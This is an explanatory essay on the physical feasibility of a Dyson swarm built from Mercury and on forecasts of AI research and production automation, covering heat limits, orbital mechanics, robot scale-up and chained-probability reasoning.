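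The first shipment would be difficult too. According to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021), a spacecraft needs to change its speed by 12.58 km a second to enter orbit around Mercury, compared with 2.83 km a second for Mars. The European and Japanese probe BepiColombo, launched in 2018, was due to take seven years to get there, flying past planets nine times on the way. Mercury also has no air to slow a lander down, and its surface temperature ranges from 449 °C by day to −170 °C at night. Solar panels on most of the planet would produce no power during the night, which lasts 88 Earth days.

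Mercury's iron is also hard to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg expect to use mostly iron, which makes up much of the planet, but nearly all of it is in the core. By Smith's figures, the crust is only 1% iron. The early collectors would have to use aluminium, magnesium and silicon instead, which together make up almost half of the crust by weight. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that the first collectors might contain less iron, and that nobody knows how to cool the hot core once miners reach it.

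### Heat on a planet that is coming apart

Heat seems a bigger problem than the scarcity of iron. Lifting most of Mercury into space in four years would take an average of 1.4 × 10^22 watts. That is 190 megawatts for each square metre of the planet's present surface, three times what a square metre of the Sun radiates. If the launchers lost only a tenth of this as heat, the ground would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate it away, which is hot enough to boil the rock and the launchers.

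If the miners kept the surface at about 730 °C (1,000 K) and shed heat only by radiation, removing the planet would take about 1,300 years with the same losses.

The departing rock could carry the waste heat with it if each kilogram left about 550 degrees hotter than it started. But the launchers would have to throw some 2.6 trillion tonnes of hot rock into space every second. Refining also takes nine times as much energy as lifting, so nearly all of it would have to take place in orbit, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

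Lighter collectors reduce the heat problem much more than they speed up the energy loop. If they weighed 39 grams per square metre, miners would need to lift only 1% of Mercury, and the planet's surface could radiate the waste heat in about 22 years. The heat limit therefore rules out dismantling all of Mercury in three decades by ordinary means, but it doesn't rule out building a thin swarm in roughly that time.

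### Getting collectors into the right orbits

Material that escapes from Mercury still circles the Sun in nearly the same plane as the planet. To surround the Sun, many collectors must move into steeply tilted orbits. Mercury travels at about 48 km a second, so turning an orbit through 90° in one manoeuvre takes about 2,300 megajoules per kilogram, some 250 times the energy needed to lift the material off Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's budget includes nothing specific for tilting the orbits.

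Sunlight could turn the collectors' orbits without propellant by pushing on them like sails. But sunlight pushes away from the Sun, so a collector would have to tilt, and only part of the push would turn its orbit. Even a perfect mirror weighing 3.92 kg per square metre would need about 600 years to turn its orbit through 90°, while one a hundred times lighter would need a little over six. A swarm that caught only 1% of the Sun's light would avoid most of this difficulty, because its collectors could all stay within about half a degree of one plane.

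Collectors on different orbits would also cross paths and shade one another. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this manageable because others have published suitable orbits and the collectors would have plenty of energy for steering. They don't estimate how often collectors would break down, or what the fragments would do to other collectors nearby.

Collectors that shade one another reduce the light the swarm can collect. Randomly scattered collectors with a total area of n complete spheres catch a fraction 1 − e^(−n) of the star's light, which is 63% for one sphere's area and 95% for three. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) concludes that swarms capturing most of a star's light would probably have several overlapping layers.

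The power would also have to reach Mercury. A beam of 5-centimetre microwaves from a transmitter one kilometre wide would spread to nearly three times the planet's width after crossing the full width of Mercury's orbit. Infrared laser beams would spread far less, but their receivers would add to the heat on Mercury.

### A smaller swarm at Mars and a larger one beyond the Earth

Smith, who wrote his study as an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, prefers Mars to Mercury because Mars is easier to reach and has a milder climate. In his plan, factories on Mars would build 5.5 billion satellites, and electromagnetic launchers would put them into orbit around the planet. Within fifty years, the satellites would supply as much power as the world used in 2019, about 18 TW.

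That is less than a Dyson swarm in the usual sense, because it would supply only about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. The efficiency of 0.74 to 2.77% "of the Sun's" output in Smith's summary can only describe losses in the system, since even 0.74% of the Sun's output would be 150 billion times the power he sets out to supply. Mars receives about a twenty-third as much sunlight per square metre as Mercury, so each satellite must have about 23 times the area to supply the same power.

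In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) studied how a sphere of solar cells around the Sun would affect the Earth. He found that only a sphere larger than the Earth's orbit could keep its cells cool enough and let life on Earth continue. His best option is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would deliver 4% of the Sun's output as electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C.

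Peters's design would also take 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon. About 30% of Mercury is rock, and if that rock contains as much silicon as the crust does, the planet holds only about a quarter of that amount.

He rejects smaller spheres because their solar cells would get too hot. A complete sphere at Mercury's distance that radiated its heat outwards would settle at about 360 °C, above what ordinary cells can tolerate. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors and heat engines could withstand higher temperatures, so this argument doesn't rule out their design.

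The effect on the Earth would be harder to avoid. If the collectors blocked the Earth's sunlight and used the energy near the Sun, the Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared, which plants can't use. The collectors could turn edge-on whenever they passed between the Earth and the Sun, but the Earth would then get the swarm's waste heat on top of its normal sunlight.

If the swarm radiated its waste heat evenly in all directions, the heat reaching the Earth would rise by the percentage of the Sun's output that the swarm caught. A swarm that caught 1% would warm the Earth by 0.7 °C before feedbacks and perhaps by 2 °C after them. A complete swarm would double the heat and warm the Earth by more than 50 °C. Universe Today's headline, *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, is therefore fair for a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit,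 but not for the partial sphere that Peters favours. Builders could try to aim the waste heat away from the Earth, but this would complicate the design.

### What a swarm would be for

Dyson thought population pressure would drive a species to use all its star's light. Armstrong and Sandberg assume for the sake of argument that humanity has a burning desire to colonize the universe, but say such a focus on one goal is unlikely in practice. They expect instead that an expanding civilization would have energy to spare and that some group within it would want to launch the probes.

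Neither argument explains why anyone would finish a swarm. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* finds that extra mass yields extremely small returns once a small sphere surrounds the star. A small sphere can catch all the light, because the area needed is proportional to the square of the distance from the star, and more material mainly lets the machines run cooler. The paper also finds no benefit in surrounding one sphere with another to reuse its waste heat, if the purpose is to send energy elsewhere or to compute as efficiently as physics allows.

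Astronomers have looked for the infrared glow that Dyson described. Wright reports that one search covered 384 nearby Sun-like stars and found no good candidates. Another used a survey of the whole sky, and its four best candidates were probably distant red giants. Searches for galaxies full of Dyson spheres have also found nothing convincing. These results are weak evidence about how hard swarms are to build. They would be surprising if swarms take only decades to build and technological civilizations are common, but such civilizations may be rare.

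### Exploratory engineering

Armstrong and Sandberg describe their method as exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics whether people could build a technology that doesn't exist yet. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-reproduction and intelligence, and to automate any task people can perform. They allow "the next few millennia" for the technology to arrive, and the 31 years start only after that.

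People who expect a Dyson swarm soon after AGI often leave out this stage. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are. Denain and Ho, whose essay gives their own views rather than Epoch AI's, quote Ajeya Cotra's view that AI civilization will probably develop things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of superhuman AI. They find it plausible that AI systems could improve very quickly once they do all AI research, but doubt that a shortage of excellent workers is the only obstacle to technologies like these spacecraft.

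They propose that some researchers follow three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Work out the time or the resources that such an AI would need to develop it.

Binder's solar design may be the only public example. Armstrong and Sandberg complete the first step for a swarm and much of the resource estimate. They say almost nothing about the AI, beyond assuming that it can automate everything, and they don't estimate how long it would take to invent and test the machines.

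Denain and Ho give two examples to show that exploratory engineering can work. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and calculated that liquid fuels could carry a rocket away from the Earth while gunpowder couldn't. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around nearly the whole world, about 19 years before anyone did it.

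They concede that they picked these examples because they succeeded, and that a list of all the failures might look much worse. Both men also proposed single machines or small groups of them, whereas a swarm needs an entire industry that works without people. Their calculations correctly showed what was possible but not when it would happen, and the same is true of the Mercury plan.

Denain and Ho argue that a lower limit on what a superintelligent AI could build is useful even if nobody can predict what it would invent. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, researchers would know which extra abilities the forecast depends on. For the Mercury plan, a study of this limit could start with the five-year delay, because it has the largest effect and depends on how fast machines can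 mine, refine and build.

### Able to build, building and built

Forecasts about Dyson swarms refer to three different events.

| Event | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI is able to build a Dyson sphere | Paul Christiano, 2023 | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| A swarm is under construction five years after AGI | Metaculus, November 2025 | 0.3% |
| The last collector starts work | Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions | About 36 years after the first mine opens |

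Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, gave his numbers in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere. Christiano found this an odd way to put it, because building one depends on a whole civilization's physical infrastructure. He took "Dyson sphere" to mean roughly a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or a little under half of the Sun's output.

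He warned that the numbers were six to nine months old and all "pretty made up". When he tried to rebuild the 2040 figure from its parts during the interview, he got about 60% instead of 40%, and said he didn't know which he would endorse. The estimates depend mostly on when AI will be able to do human jobs. He allowed only a couple of years between that point and being able to build a Dyson sphere, and gave no engineering calculation to support that gap.

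The meaning of "able" was also unclear in *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?*, a prediction market opened after the interview. One user asked whether an AI would qualify if it could only draw up the plans, and the market's creator answered that it must also be able to command enough industry to build the sphere. Being able to build a swarm means very little without a time limit, since, as another user remarked, humans are arguably capable already and would just take a long time.

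The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (2024), by the user will_aldred, concerns something easier to observe. Its 46 forecasters gave a 0.3% chance that construction would be under way. They gave a 0.8% chance that another spacecraft would have overtaken Voyager 1 as the most distant from Earth by then, and a 20% chance that nuclear fusion would provide more than a tenth of the world's energy.

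Christiano and the Metaculus forecasters could both be right if AI became able to build a swarm and almost nobody wanted to start one. It seems more likely that they disagree about how quickly AGI would lead to industry in space. The 0.3% is rough, since very few people answered and small probabilities are hard to estimate, but an error large enough to explain the difference would be surprising.

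Neither forecast gives a date for a finished swarm. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, if the first mine on Mercury opened in 2040, the last collectors would be in place around 2076. Taking the whole planet apart within two years would require a delay in their loop of about five weeks, less than half a Mercury year, between lifting the rock and switching on the collector.

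## What near-term automation milestones say about the far scenarios

Because no machine can mine Mercury yet and no factory can copy itself, the evidence available now mostly concerns AI that writes software and helps with AI research. Ajeya Cotra, now at the research group METR, has proposed milestones that lead from this kind of work to an industry that runs without people.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

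In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages of automation by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all its people, or all its AI systems, disappeared.

- Adequacy: without people, output falls by less than 100%, because the machines can just about carry on alone.
- Parity: losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner only gets in a computer's way.

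Even adequacy is a demanding milestone. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but if everyone stopped farming, the machines would stand idle and output would fall to zero. Cotra says the same has always been true of every major sector.

She applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to build and run AI, including chips, chip plants, the machines inside them and power stations. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research quotes two of her median dates in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). The other entries in the table are her rougher guesses from early 2026 or follow from the definitions.

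| Stage | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, perhaps already reached | No later than production parity |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | After production parity |

Greenblatt's own medians are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also covers warfare.

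A laboratory can reach parity and still depend heavily on its people. Suppose it makes 100 units of progress a year, but would make 20 without its AI systems and 25 without its people. It has reached parity because losing the AI systems would reduce its output more, but people still quadruple that output. An industry in that position could run short of workers as it grew, so the weak-link argument would still apply. Supremacy in production is much closer to the full automation that the growth models assume.

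Cotra expects production to follow research quickly. At research parity, millions of AI researchers would be at work instead of thousands of people, and she thinks they would soon produce AI that learns new skills, including mining and robot control, from far less data. After that, the main work left would be installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. That is a lot to build in the two and a half years between her medians. Binder's planner, with as many working robots as it could use, took about that long just to double energy output.

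### AI that needs no people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a related milestone, self-sufficient AI. This is a population of AI systems, together with its chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thinks it might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The milestone is close to adequacy in AI production, but it also requires that the population be able to grow.

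The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If technicians still maintained the power grid by hand, the AI population might not meet it, even if it could have learned the job. Cotra expects regulation, company culture and physical bottlenecks to delay automation of the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough, because faster and cheaper production would be so valuable. Her estimate is plausible for chip design, which is desk work at companies that already use AI, but less convincing for mines and power grids, where other firms own the equipment and regulators have more say.

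Self-sufficiency also implies no particular growth rate. An AI population that doubled every 70 years would qualify, though Cotra expects much faster growth.

### Robots, tacit knowledge and supply chains

The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee debated the difference between their forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

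Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years earlier he had reported on Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch on a university campus. The robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but they still haven't, probably because of repair costs, human supervision and thin profits. Humanoid robots are much harder to make. Their hands lack the touch sensors and fine control of a human hand. They also need to be durable, because a robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

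Cotra thinks humanoid robots do little useful work today mainly because the AI that controls them isn't good enough. She says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots a year, so better AI would have robots to control.

Lee says that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, durable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Steady doubling would take about that long. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled output every year, they would have built 1.3 million by the end of 2032, 20 million by the end of 2036, 100 million during 2039 and a billion during 2042. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's robots are good enough for those 10 to 20 years to have begun, but given these figures they needn't disagree much about how fast factories can expand.

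If each robot lasted only a week, the same figures would put about 200,000 at work at the end of 2036 instead of 20 million, a setback of nearly seven years. Cotra's median for production parity also looks early on these figures. She thinks a reasonably sized AI population needs millions of bodies, so 1.3 million humanoids by 2032 would be too few unless output more than doubled each year or specialised machines did much of the work.

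Lee's other objection is that much industrial knowledge isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra instead imagines AI systems working alongside the experts for years and learning what they know. Companies would pay for that training because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is already struggling to meet demand. Lee wasn't sure that replacing a plant's workers would make the plant much faster, though he agreed that anyone who could build more plants would profit.

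The argument about profit gets weaker further up the supply chain. No one would make much money by automating a single repair job at a Chilean mine, but the mine still needs it done. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs, leaving people with the remaining tasks, which are scattered around the world. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots can work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Her ten-year forecast depends heavily on that generality, because nobody will train a machine specially for every small task.

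Lee and Cotra agree on a weaker milestone. Lee thinks AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. He expects this to require tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks thousands might eventually be enough. She guesses today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers and would like someone to track the number as it falls. She also sees a second route, in which very intelligent AI skips humanoids and invents microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts such technology would come quickly.

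### Where the measures stand in late 2026

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, so forecasters can't rely on them to track progress beyond that point.

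Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used that trend to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In Cotra's terms, that is parity in software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thinks that the horizon doubles every 4 months, not every 5.5, and that an automated coder needs a horizon of one year, not three.

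A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028. But Kokotajlo requires an 80% success rate, and horizons at that rate are shorter, so they would reach a working year later unless the trend speeds up. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group he leads, moved its forecast dates slightly earlier and began to use evidence on productivity and revenue as well.

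The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Greenblatt estimates that it is around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as it is on METR's tasks. His AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two software projects, with a couple of hours of instructions from him. On an AI research problem that others had already worked on extensively, they made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress. They were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue and wasted time on small adjustments.

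Another reader argued in a comment that the long software projects mostly split into small steps that a large team could do without understanding the whole project. Greenblatt largely agreed, but pointed out that AI could speed up a lot of research this way.

Mathematics fits the pattern, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In late November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is remarkable evidence of reasoning ability, but a computer can't check a mine or a power station that way.

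Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% six months earlier. This figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It doesn't mean that Claude does a quarter of the work alone, or show how much faster the research goes. *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI has rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement and that Google's Sergey Brin says the company is "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI means recursive self-improvement.

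Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, thinks all the pieces are in place to automate the engineering side of AI development, and that AI may also come to produce original ideas if current trends continue. He co-founded Anthropic, though he says he relies mainly on public information. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* offers a more detailed outside check, dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI can automate each. The ratings are Epoch staff's judgements, so they complement experiments but can't replace them.

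According to 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, a 2025 METR trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, while a later trial, which had problems with its method, suggested a speedup. Cotra wants many more such trials, including some inside AI companies.

### Why the milestones don't settle the argument

In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin said that some informed people think AI will add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while others think growth will peak at 1,000% a year or more. He and Cotra call this a thousandfold disagreement. In doubling times the gap is about a hundredfold, because output doubles in 30 years at 2.3% growth and in three and a half months at 1,000%.

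Cotra traces the dispute to the two growth records that also divide economists, 150 years of steady growth and 10,000 years of acceleration. She says sceptics think people have always expected the latest invention to transform the economy, so a detailed story about robots building robots doesn't impress them. Their opponents, she says, think sceptics name one bottleneck after another without showing why any of them would hold growth at 2%, or even 10%.

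Agreement about AGI can hide disagreement about how capable AI will become. On a panel in New York, a moderator asked whether AI would be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, and seven or eight of about ten panellists said it probably would. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra pressed some of them, they switched to a much weaker definition of AGI.

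Faster automation of research would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved. The sceptics would change their minds only if they saw AI's effects on construction, electricity use and total output.

### Six links and what to watch

Six links connect automated AI research to a Dyson swarm: research automation, broad cognitive automation, capable robots, self-reproducing industry, permission and investment, and industry in space. The smaller scenarios need fewer of them. Growth of 10% in the United States might need only broad cognitive automation, investment and some success with robots. Growth of 30% worldwide probably needs capable robots everywhere. An industry that doubles every year also has to make its own machines, and solar equipment that doubles in weeks also needs new designs and very fast construction. A thousandfold rise in energy use would need all of this and, because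 of waste heat, probably industry in space for its last few doublings. Orbital data centres are an exception, since they don't need automated industry.

| Link | State in 2026 | What would count as observing it |
|---|---|---|
| Research automation | AI leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, on its own rating | Independent trials in which AI makes whole research projects several times as fast |
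| Broad cognitive automation | Expert scores on job tests, little economic effect | AI runs ordinary businesses for months, and output per office worker rises sharply |
| Capable robots | At most tens of thousands of humanoids a year | Output doubles every year for several years, and robots work for years between major repairs |
| Self-reproducing industry | None | Robot and chip output multiplies while their whole supply chain employs fewer people |
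| Permission and investment | The largest AI investors spend under 1% of world output | A large economy reinvests 40% of its output or more, and permits take weeks |
| Industry in space | A few test satellites | Factories off the Earth make working equipment from local material |

The gap between research automation and broad cognitive automation is easy to underestimate. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a test built from realistic job tasks, while AI's economic effects stayed small. Most jobs lack the clear tasks and endpoints of a test. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes attempts to measure the difference, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments are small, but steady profits without human rescue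 would be better evidence that AI can do ordinary work than another high test score.

Total robot output is informative only alongside price and repair records. Lee would watch humanoids in particular. If specialised robots multiplied and humanoids didn't, he would conclude that people were still doing the last 1% of each job. Cotra would count any machine that took over part of the AI supply chain. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares robots with earlier products and looks at how long factories take to build and how quickly suppliers could provide parts.

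A self-reproducing industry should show up in ordinary statistics. Binder's simulation suggests that the earliest sign would be in machinery and metal production. Electricity supply would respond later but is harder to misread. For a large country to double its supply in four years would be unprecedented. The fast scenarios would look doubtful if supply were still growing by 3 or 4% a year, roughly today's pace, several years after AI could do all desk work.

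Investment would have to rise too. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the main threats to current trends. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's growth simulation, includes extra costs for expanding capital too quickly.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, estimates that the effective computing power available to AI grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from better algorithms, then rounds down. Spending can't keep growing at that rate. It starts at just under 1% of world output and would exceed all of world output in five or six years unless the economy itself grew far faster. The report leaves out robotics and legal limits, and says nobody can be certain that even a superintelligent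 AI could build Dyson spheres.

### What six probabilities of 80% imply

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a scenario needs all six links and that each has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The chance of the whole chain is

0.8^6 = 26%

This multiplication is valid because each 80% assumes that the earlier links have held. A forecaster who judges each link separately and then multiplies treats the links as independent, which they almost certainly aren't. AI that could do all research would also help design robots, and cheap robots would attract investment.

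For example, say there is a 75% chance that physical automation turns out to be easy, so that each link has a 95% chance, and a 25% chance that it turns out to be hard, so that each has only 35%. Judged separately, every link still has an 80% chance. But the chance that all six hold is

0.75 × 0.95^6 + 0.25 × 0.35^6 = 55%

which is more than twice as high. Links can also work against each other. If AI took over office work quickly, frightened voters might ban robots. Six links that each have an 80% chance are compatible with anything from zero to 80% for the whole chain.

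The number of links is partly a choice as well. Ten links at 80% each give a combined probability of only 11%, so a sceptic can make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. A chain also leaves out alternative routes, such as Cotra's microscopic machines.

The same arithmetic shows how much a near-term milestone can reveal. If a scenario can't happen without the milestone, then

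chance of the scenario after the milestone = earlier chance of the scenario / earlier chance of the milestone

Once a link that had an 80% chance is achieved, the scenario becomes 1.25 times as likely, whether or not the links are independent. The 26% becomes 33%, and the 55% becomes 69%. Someone who had given that link only a 20% chance should multiply their forecast by five. Automated coding would therefore barely change the far forecasts of people who already expected it, but it should greatly raise the forecasts of people who thought it nearly impossible.

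### From an AGI date to a date for the Sun

Dates for the larger scenarios usually have three parts:

date = year of AGI + lag + number of doublings × doubling time

The lag is the time from AGI until robots work and industry has begun to grow quickly. The table uses an AGI date of 2032 and a lag of five years, again only for illustration. It leaves out any growth in energy use before 2037.

| Energy use | Doublings | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every four years |
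|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's | 3.3 | 2040 | 2044 | 2050 |
| A thousand times today's | 10 | 2047 | 2057 | 2077 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 2081 | 2125 | 2213 |

If AGI came ten years later, every date would move back by ten years. Adding one year to the doubling time would delay the tenfold rise by only about three years, but would delay using the Sun's whole output by 44. For the largest scenarios, the speed of physical construction therefore matters far more than the date of AGI, although forecasters have spent much more effort on the date. A constant doubling time is unrealistic over 44 doublings, since industry would have to move off the Earth during that period.

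The lag is hard to test early. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. A commenter understood him to expect half of those jobs to disappear within ten years of AGI, and proposed a bet that employment would fall by 5% in the first year. But they admitted that the losses would probably start slowly and speed up, in which case first-year employment would be weak evidence about the lag.

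Adding a median lag to a median AGI date doesn't necessarily give the median date of the outcome that follows. Suppose each of two stages has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 20, so each has a median of 2 years. If the stages are independent, the chance that both are quick is 36%, and the median total is 22 years rather than the 4 years you get by adding the medians. If the same obstacle caused both long delays, so that they always occurred together, the median total would be 4 years.

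For the same reason, the gap between two median dates can exaggerate the expected wait. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a wait of only about 1.75 years if research parity arrives before 2035. Cotra may likewise expect a wait shorter than the 2.5 years between her medians for research parity and production parity, which would leave even less time to build the robots.
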